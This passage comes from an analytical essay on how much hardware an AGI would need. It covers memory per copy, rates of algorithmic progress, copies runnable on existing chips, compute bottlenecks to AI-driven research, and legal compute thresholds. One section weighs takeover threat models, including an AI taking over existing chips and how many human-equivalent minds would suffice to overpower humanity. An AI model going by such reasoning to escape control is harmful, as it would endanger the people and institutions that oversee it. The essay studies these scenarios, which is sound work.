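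The figure of 10,000 assumes dense arithmetic. If multiplying by zeros raises the requirement to Cannell's 10^17 FLOP/s per copy, there is enough computing power for only ten copies. A program that skipped the zeros would lose much of the benefit of batching. At 0.1 spikes a second and 100 steps a second, each copy would use about one synapse in 1,000 at each step. Different copies would mostly use different synapses, so a thousand copies together would use each weight only about once per step. Kimi K3 has a milder form of this problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that each token uses 16 of the model's 896 specialised experts, so an expert handles on average only one token in 56.

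Even if each copy of a mind had to fetch its data separately, 1,000 GPUs that each read 10^12 bytes a second could supply ten copies at Cannell's rate of 10^14 bytes a second. A machine of this size would therefore run at least several copies, provided they could all use the same stored weights.

Copies might not be able to share one set of weights if each keeps learning. Two copies that learn different jobs end up with different weights, and each copy that needed its own full set would require another 1,250 GPUs. The copies could pool what they learn, or each could store only its changes. At Byrnes's rate of 100 bits a second, a year of learning comes to 0.4 GB, so the changes for 10,000 copies would take only 4 TB. But this assumes that a system can store new knowledge compactly and still use it quickly, which Cannell disputes.

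Each copy also needs its own short-term memory. At one byte per neuron, 10,000 copies would use 200 TB, twice as much as the synapses they share. Language models already have this problem. In Nvidia's setup for the August 2026 version of V4-Pro, the memory left over holds about 3.1 million tokens, enough for only three requests of a million tokens each.

### Training a large model on one GPU

Yuan and colleagues built a system that keeps a model's weights in ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU one layer at a time, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in GPU memory. While the GPU works on one layer, the system sends it the next. With a single H200 GPU and 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, they trained models of up to 120 billion parameters.

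The system is much slower than a cluster. On an RTX 3090, the gaming card that came before the 4090, it trained a model with 14 billion parameters at 341 tokens a second. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 280 billion tokens for a model of that size, which would take 26 years at that speed. Yuan and colleagues tested accuracy on a much smaller job, in which they trained existing models further on about 276,500 maths problems. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38% to 93%, about the same as with conventional software.

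The method depends on batching. In one test, the GPU processed about 160,000 tokens in each training step, so the time spent moving weights hardly mattered. But a single mind would process only one thought at a time. If it had to read 100 TB through the 26 GB/s link that Yuan and colleagues describe, one pass would take more than an hour, and Cannell's brain-sized network makes 100 passes a second. One GPU can therefore work with a model much larger than its memory, but it can't run one at human speed if every thought uses most of the weights.

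Byrnes and Cannell could settle their dispute with a machine that learns as wide a range of things as a person does, from as little experience. Engineers could reduce its memory in stages and measure how fast it thought and how fast it learned an unfamiliar job. If a 100 GB version thought and learned as well as the original, Byrnes would be right that a gaming PC has enough memory. If the machine became much slower at either while it still had tens of terabytes, Cannell would be right that an AGI needs hundreds of GPUs.

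## Whether better algorithms can replace hardware

If the first AGI needs a datacentre, how quickly algorithms improve will determine how soon smaller machines will suffice. The record of language models is long enough to give some idea of that pace, though estimates differ more than tenfold.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, the figure Ngo quoted to Yudkowsky. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

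Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted equations to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months. The tests measured how well a model predicts text, so the estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to do this. It leaves out later stages, such as training the model to reason through a problem before answering.

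Tests of broader ability become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They estimated how much extra compute alone raises ability and credited the rest of the improvement to better methods. By this estimate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. The step that separates compute from methods depends on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

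The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used a simpler method and got a higher figure. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of about a dozen scores on a combined index of ten tests, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

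The individual lines fall by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less. Grok 3's wasteful training exaggerates the fall, since nobody had discovered a huge improvement in that week, but even without Grok 3 the line falls about 3,000-fold a year. In its full post, MIRI guesses an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One critic in the comments thought the method unreliable but predicted a fairly similar rate for the score of one DeepSeek model, a 13-fold fall over the next year compared with MIRI's 20-fold.

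MIRI's estimate is for catching up, which means repeating a known result with less compute. This can be much easier than getting the result first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute to train. The catch-up rate is therefore relevant to who will own an AGI three years after the first. It is little help in predicting who can build the first, because there will be no equally capable model whose answers it can be trained on.

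Some of the compute saved in training is used up later in running the model. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote far more text to reach each answer.

### From Grok 4 to one gaming card

Grok 4's training run would take one RTX 4090 about 190,000 years. For the card to do the same job in one year, algorithms would have to become about 190,000 times as efficient. The table shows how long this improvement would take at each estimated rate, assuming the rate stayed constant. One rate is a personal guess by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, who now thinks training methods and data together improve about tenfold a year.

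| Estimate | Saving per year | Range | Years to save 190,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 11 (3 to 30) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 7 (3 to 18) |
| Anson Ho's own guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 5 (3 to 18) |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 3 to 4 (2 to 18) |

Better chips would shorten the wait from 11 years to nine, if computation per dollar grows by about 30% a year, as Epoch estimates.

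No data show that any of these trends can continue that far. The 2024 estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction in compute over 11 years, and most of MIRI's lines cover less than two years. The calculation is also based on Grok 4, which is not an AGI. If the first AGI takes 100 times as much compute, the wait would be about four years longer at a threefold annual reduction.

The result still helps in judging Byrnes's three-year window. A training run of Grok 4's size would shrink to one GPU in that time only at MIRI's highest figure, though Byrnes expects a method that never needs that much compute.

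### Whether small machines get the same savings

A saving measured on large training runs may not be available on small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training and comparing small versions of a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without the main refinements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor. Their largest network had 29 million parameters.

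The refinements to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same small fraction of compute at every network size, but the LSTM fell further behind the modern Transformer as networks grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues call an improvement that saves a larger fraction of compute at larger scales scale-dependent.

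They extended the trend to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would cut the compute needed 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data, would cut it another 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements would bring the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 to 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction might be 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

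Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones have. This weakens the case that steady progress will bring AGI to a gaming card, but less than it first appears to. An RTX 4090 does 10^16 FLOP in two minutes and about a fifth of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so an owner willing to wait a year would get most of the savings in the study. Small machines would be at a disadvantage if some method helped only at 10^25 FLOP or more, but we can't tell from the study whether any such method exists.

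Scale-dependence also makes it risky to extrapolate from past rates. If developers invented nothing new and only trained larger Transformers, the compute saving measured against LSTMs would still grow by about 63% a year, even though there would be no progress relative to other Transformers. Some of the estimated gain therefore comes from comparing Transformers with giant LSTMs that nobody built.

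The size of the effect is uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate, because they count the mixture-of-experts design as a constant twofold saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites later studies that put the saving at 7-fold for a run of 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold for one of 10^20, and both estimates rise as runs get larger. Forethought also thinks it likely that training models to reason works much better on large models, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

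Good design greatly reduced the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3, but not enough to make training practical on one GPU. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3's run would still have taken 318 years on one chip. DeepSeek's most important improvements also work best at large scale.

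### Better data and better networks

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran an experiment much closer to what one card can do. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could do in 33 hours. They then tested the models on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice.

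Over the six years, better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest text and recipe needed only about 15-fold less compute than the oldest pair, an improvement of 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a 190,000-fold reduction would take 27 years.

Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture some improvements. They think better model design helped mainly by making very large runs possible, since training at that scale otherwise tends to break down. They also suspect that carefully selected text helps small models most, because large models have room to absorb poor text too. So their 1.57 is a reasonable estimate for a hobbyist training a small language model, but it probably understates progress at the large companies.

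Byrnes also thinks people have overestimated progress in the learning algorithm itself. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, changes to the algorithm since 2018 have produced less than a tenfold saving in compute, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining improvement to better data, software that makes fuller use of the chips, and methods that let a model handle longer texts.

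Byrnes's main check is nanochat, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that the roughly 600-fold saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it. Training GPT-2 took 32 of Google's AI chips a week, while training nanochat took eight H100s three hours. That is 24 GPU-hours, so one H100 would need a day if it could run the job alone at the same efficiency.

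Critics in the comments listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One, an optimiser called Muon, might give a twofold saving on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study deliberately stopped in 2023. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, accepted part of the criticism. His tenfold figure replaced an earlier estimate of three- to fivefold.

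Although Byrnes is the leading advocate of one GPU, he argues that algorithms improve slowly, because researchers quickly get close to the best a given method can do. If he is right, a new brain-like method would not go through the years of inefficiency that Greenblatt expects.

The slow progress since 2018 fits that explanation, but it could also mean that large improvements exist and are very hard to find. If the first brain-like AGI needed 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, progress of 30% a year would take 26 years to reduce that to one lifetime's worth. Byrnes himself says the comparison with language models isn't strong evidence. He adds that experiments with a brain-like method would be cheap, which should speed up the search, but this assumes the method already needs little compute.

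### What it takes to discover a better algorithm

Even if a better algorithm would run on one GPU, its inventors might need a datacentre to find it. To estimate how much hardware past discoveries took, Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used for the experiments in the original paper (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

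The Transformer needed little computation. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together were about as fast as one RTX 4090. One of these gaming cards could repeat all their published experiments in less than six days. About half of the innovations on the list would have needed no more computation than training GPT-2 did, and about half would have needed no more than eight H100s.

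Those figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests on larger models. The list also includes only innovations that two companies adopted and described publicly. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of computation, the total computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, which would take 380 years on one RTX 4090.

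An inventor must also recognise that an idea is good. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement can look minor, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Chinchilla scaling, for example, took many expensive runs to find, and its advantage was small until training runs became very large. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

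Byrnes can fairly claim that a small group could invent something as important as the Transformer. Advocates of a datacentre can answer that others had to spend far more to discover how important the Transformer was. That matters for a brain-like method only if it also does nothing impressive until someone runs it on a large machine. AI systems that do research might speed up the search for better algorithms, but they would need chips for their experiments too.

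### What already fits on one card

The most direct evidence comes from models that people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models small enough for one top-end gaming card matched the scores of the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. Models with freely downloadable weights, including those too large for a home computer, were about four months behind the best closed models in May 2026.

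If AGI comes from language models and the gap stays this short, a model with the same test scores would run on a gaming card well within Byrnes's three years. This is the best support for his 75% estimate that doesn't depend on his view of the brain. But it applies only to the hardware needed to run a model, since companies train these small models on large clusters and often use bigger models to teach them. Small models may also do better on tests than in real work. As MIRI's critic noted, newer models are more likely to have got some of their scores from training aimed at the tests, and running a company takes more than the ability to score well on them.

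Estimates based on prices suggest a slower decline in running costs. In a separate study that Byrnes quotes, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of fixed quality about threefold a year. At that rate, an AGI that started on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 370 after three years, which is fewer than the 2,000 implied by the older figure for image recognition but far more than one. Byrnes thinks most of this saving comes from distillation, so it would also depend on someone continuing to train better large models.

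Much smaller systems can do well at a single kind of task. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. It solved 45% of the first version's puzzles and 8% of the harder second version's, beating several well-known language models of the time. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 14 megabytes and would fit in the memory of Yudkowsky's 286.

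The best language models have since overtaken it. It had also trained specifically on such puzzles and could not read a sentence or write a program. Like Christiano's chess example, the result doesn't show how large a network must be to learn any skill it encounters.

Training a capable system without help from a larger model would be more informative than further shrinking distilled models. If a group trained a system from scratch on a few gaming cards, and it learned several unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person, that would be strong evidence that one GPU would be enough, even if the system knew far less than a chatbot. Suppose instead that a brain-like method began to do impressive work but needed thousands of chips, and several years of research failed to reduce that number much. Byrnes would then be wrong about how quickly researchers make a new method efficient, and Greenblatt would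 look right to expect a long period in which only large clusters could run it.

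## How much more hardware a superhuman system would need

A human-level AGI could become superhuman by thinking faster, running as many copies, using a larger network or spending longer on each problem. All of these take more hardware, and the amount depends on how much the first copy needed. Better algorithms could also make the AGI more capable on the chips it already has.

### Speed, copies and size

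Thinking ten times as fast takes ten times the FLOP/s and ten times the memory bandwidth, but no more memory. An AGI that needs 10^14 FLOP/s to think at human speed could therefore run ten times as fast on a GPU that does 10^15, if the GPU could also read its memory fast enough. Bandwidth might be too low for this. A GPU with the RTX 4090's bandwidth could read only about a third of a 100 GB memory in a tenth of the time a human thought takes.

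Running many copies of a network at once makes better use of a chip than running one, because the copies can share the data the chip fetches. In 2015 Cannell estimated that one GPU could run 100 copies of a network with a billion synapses at 10 steps a second, but a single copy at only about 50 steps a second. The 100 copies would together do about 20 times as much work as the single copy.

More copies may not help with problems that need a better mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. If he is right, a million copies of an average programmer would not be a superintelligence,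 though a million copies of von Neumann might be.

A larger network might manage what no number of copies could. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much training data, so it takes ten times the compute to run and 100 times the compute to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure that implies a gain of about 15 points on Epoch's capability index for every tenfold increase in training compute. The 100-fold increase would therefore add about 30 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The figure comes from comparing different language models, so it may include some of the benefit of better methods, and a brain-like algorithm might improve at a different rate.

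Whether anyone could train the larger network depends on how much compute the first one needed. Byrnes guesses that training an AGI takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on ten H100s. A network ten times larger would take those ten chips about four years, but Colossus 2 could do the arithmetic in 23 minutes, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent. If the first AGI took 10^28 FLOP, the larger one would take 21 years on Colossus 2.

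### How many copies existing chips could run

The hardware overhang is easiest to see by dividing the computing power of existing chips by the amount one copy of the system needs. The table is again based on 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU and ignores memory.

| Chips | Copies at 10^14 FLOP/s | Copies at 10^15 FLOP/s | Copies at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 200,000 GPUs | 2 million | 200,000 | 2,000 |
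| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100-equivalents) | 15 million | 1.5 million | 15,000 |
| AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 (12 to 16 million) | 120 to 160 million | 12 to 16 million | 120,000 to 160,000 |

Byrnes expects hundreds of millions of copies, which is about right for the near future if each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s. At Cannell's figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, the world's chips would support fewer copies than a small city has people. If each copy needed all of Colossus 2, the world's chips would support about ten.

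Memory limits could lower all these numbers. The cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with 80 GB each, has 16,000 TB of memory. Copies that shared one set of weights would fit easily. If each copy kept its own set, the cluster could hold 160,000 copies at Byrnes's limit of 100 GB, but only 160 at Cannell's 100 TB. So even on Byrnes's figures, two million copies would have to share most of their weights.

Cannell and one of his readers made a similar calculation in 2015, assuming that 1,000 GPUs would run one AGI at human speed. The reader said a company could buy 100,000 GPUs for $100 million and have an AGI at least 100 times as fast as a person. Cannell broadly agreed, but said that 1,000 GPUs per brain was an average that applied only when many copies shared the work. He thought a realistic system might need all 100,000 GPUs from the start and run about 100 copies at once. That machine would have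 been larger than any supercomputer of the time. By his figures, a GPU then did about 10^12 FLOP/s, so 1,000 of them equalled one of the GPUs in the table. Under the same assumption about the brain, 200,000 of the GPUs in the table would run 200,000 copies, while 200,000 GPUs from 2015 would have run 200.

A different method starts from the amount of text AI systems write. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tests, language models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives a workforce of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. If it had to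 think 100 times as long for each day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, still far more than the few thousand researchers such a company employs.

### Cannell's case against a sudden takeoff

Cannell doubts that an AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days, even with a large overhang. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that such a jump would need a gain of many orders of magnitude in software, chip efficiency or the number of chips.

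He thinks a huge gain in software is unlikely because evolution and AI researchers have searched widely and arrived at much the same methods. He compares the search with video games, where programmers took only a few years to find most of what each new console could do. No programmer, however clever, is going to run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600 from the 1970s. His argument contradicts Byrnes's view that the cortex uses a method nobody has found, so it will not persuade anyone who shares that view.

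Physical limits also restrict how much chips can improve. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-13 joules per operation. A machine a million times as efficient would use 10^-19 joules per operation, about 30 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit. He thinks that is too little for a reliable signal of several bits, unless the machine gives up something else, such as size or speed.

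Making new chips takes months or years, so the remaining option is to take over more of the existing ones. In 2023 Cannell estimated that there were fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world and that training a human-level AGI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. He assumed that each further level of ability would take ten times as much compute as the one before. If human level took 10^26 FLOP, training the next level would have taken all those GPUs 12 days. If it took 10^24, the next two levels would have taken a little over a day in total, and a third another 12 days. Renting all the GPUs would have cost over $1 million an hour, and he thought only about a tenth were available to rent.

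This part of Cannell's case has weakened. Colossus 2 alone now has nearly 1.5 times the computing power he allowed for the whole world. At peak speed, it could reach one level beyond a 10^26 FLOP system in eight days, or three levels beyond a 10^24 FLOP system in nine. Cannell expected hardware growth to shift his estimates, but pointed out that people and their AI tools also become harder to outcompete each year.

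His best-known argument is about energy. Suppose matching one person takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and a superintelligence able to overpower humanity must match 10 billion people. It would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts (TW), over 20 times as much electricity as the world generates.

Critics replied that nobody defends the figure of 10 billion. One thought that 10 million would probably be enough, and that an AI could do with far fewer because human economies are so badly coordinated. Most people aren't trying to solve the problems that matter for taking over the world. They drive, stack shelves or play computer games, and a few per cent of the economy goes on fighting. Byrnes, who often pictures the danger as a million John von Neumanns, thought 5,000 brains would do, since Hitler and Stalin had one each. (Both also had millions of people who obeyed them, which an AI would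 have to obtain somehow.)

| Human equivalents | GPUs, at 10 each | Power, at 10 kW each | GPUs, if one copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 50 MW | 500 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 10,000 MW | 100,000 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 100,000 MW | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 100 TW | 1 billion |

Even on Cannell's figures, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support a million von Neumanns, though running them would take about eight sites with the power of Colossus 2. He answered that 10 billion was his estimate for a system with more intelligence than all of humanity, including its computers and other AIs, and that taking over the world would probably require less. His argument is therefore good evidence against an AI that outthinks civilisation overnight, but it doesn't rule out a superintelligence in the usual sense, which only has to far exceed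 the best individual humans.

### Spending longer on each problem

An AI can also go beyond its usual ability by working on a problem for longer or trying it many times. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually detailed costs. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Five AI models each had one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours to write a proof that a computer could check.

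A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought the total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

So Astra solved two and a half times as many problems with 11 times the money. The three additional solutions each cost between $363 and $1,384, so Astra could not have found them on the original budget. But most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. Epoch did not vary the budget systematically, so we can't tell from these results how much another tenfold increase would achieve. Some of the money also went on writing proofs in a form a computer can check, which can take far more work than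 the mathematics itself.

The successful runs needed little hardware. Astra cost $247 for 16 hours, or about $15 an hour, which would rent 12 A100s at the 2023 price that Byrnes quotes. It probably used less hardware than that, since OpenAI's prices presumably include some profit. If a model is good enough, a dozen GPUs' worth of computing for less than a day can produce a result that Bloom considers worthy of a leading journal. The older models made no progress with the same budget, so more computation did not make up for a weaker model.

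According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. AI companies have disclosed little about how they get such results, so outsiders can't tell how much came from a better model and how much from longer computation.

### AI research on a fixed set of chips

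If AI systems could improve their own algorithms fast enough, a developer might go from AGI to superintelligence without buying more chips. But the research needs chips for experiments, so if a company had a million AI researchers and no additional chips, the researchers might just spend a long time waiting to run their experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula is:

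research output = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and σ is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1 and σ is 2, multiplying the researchers by 100 raises output 30-fold, because careful thought can replace many experiments. If σ is 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double output, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output, however many researchers are added.

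Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they measured how far the companies switched from people to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which means AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the cost of an experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Values below zero are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

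The data can't show which assumption is right. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. When they calculated the price of compute differently, their higher estimate fell to 0.89, which would also cap progress. In 2026 both joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive.

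Tadepalli describes analyses from Forethought in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI already does all AI research, and ask whether progress would then accelerate on the same chips. The answer depends on the return to research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each improvement leads to a larger one, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If it less than doubles efficiency (a return below 1), progress slows down.

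Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, cite returns of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Using averages from those areas, they calculate that efficiency would double nine times in about 17 months, with each doubling taking three quarters as long as the one before. If all of this 512-fold improvement went into reducing the compute each copy needs, a cluster that started with 2,000 copies at 10^17 FLOP/s each would end with about a million.

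The calculation ignores limits on compute and data. Two of the three estimated returns could plausibly be below 1, and all three come from years when companies were buying chips as fast as they could. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to research may have come from those chips. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, partly because nobody knows how much better AI could get at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

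Cunningham and colleagues look at the present, when AI does only part of the research. They put the return on research inputs at 1, because those inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. Each extra point on Epoch's capability index would then have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points. That comes to 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback from AI to research seems to be getting stronger.

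This doesn't contradict Forethought, because the loop could be too weak now and strong enough once AI does all the research. The disagreement is about the return to research and whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop first. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for the efficiency of AI researchers, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. He argues that AI must also learn to do a growing share of research tasks, since people would otherwise hold up the rest. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would probably lower that figure.

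Central estimates run from 1 to 1.9, so even a moderate shortage of experiments could decide the outcome. Running more AI researchers can also cause that shortage, because on a fixed set of chips the computing power they use has to be taken from other work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

All these estimates are for language models, whose full-size experiments are extremely expensive. If training an AGI takes 10^28 FLOP, Colossus 2 can do one full run every 11 weeks at peak speed. If it takes Byrnes's 2 × 10^22, the same site has enough compute for over 6,000 runs a day. A shortage of compute would then hardly slow the research at first, though each run might still take days or weeks. An AGI that needs one GPU would therefore leave more room for a fast takeoff, because existing chips could run far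 more copies of it and those copies could test far more ideas.

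## Control by rules, monitoring and testing at each hardware scale

Informal control of an AGI requires people to know who is building it, to be able to stop them, and to have time to find and fix mistakes. How hard this is depends largely on how many people own enough hardware. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 would fill about ten sites the size of Colossus 2. The same chips would make 12,000 to 16,000 clusters of 1,000 H100s, roughly the cluster size needed under Cannell's memory estimate. If one gaming card is enough, the buyers of some 130,000 RTX 4090s already had the hardware by early 2023. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the new method he describes is public.

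### Which training runs the limits would catch

Existing laws identify large AI projects by their training compute. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. These laws help governments find out who is building a large model, but none of them limits the size of a training run, and they give governments little power to stop one.

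MIRI has proposed much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

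The table converts each limit into years of work by one chip. The conversion uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, and a further assumption that the RTX 4090 runs at peak speed.

| Limit | FLOP | Years on one H100 | Time on 1,000 H100s | Years on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: approval needed | 10^22 | 0.3 | 3 hours | 4 |
| MIRI: ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 3 | 28 hours | 38 |
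| MIRI: ban on new training | 10^24 | 32 | 12 days | 380 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 320 | 4 months | 3,800 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 3,200 | 3 years | 38,000 |

An AGI that took 10^28 FLOP to train would exceed every limit in the table by a factor of at least 100. A cluster of 1,000 H100s does about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is over the European limit but a third of the American one. A training run of under four months on that cluster would fall below all three legal limits, though it would break MIRI's ban after 12 days.

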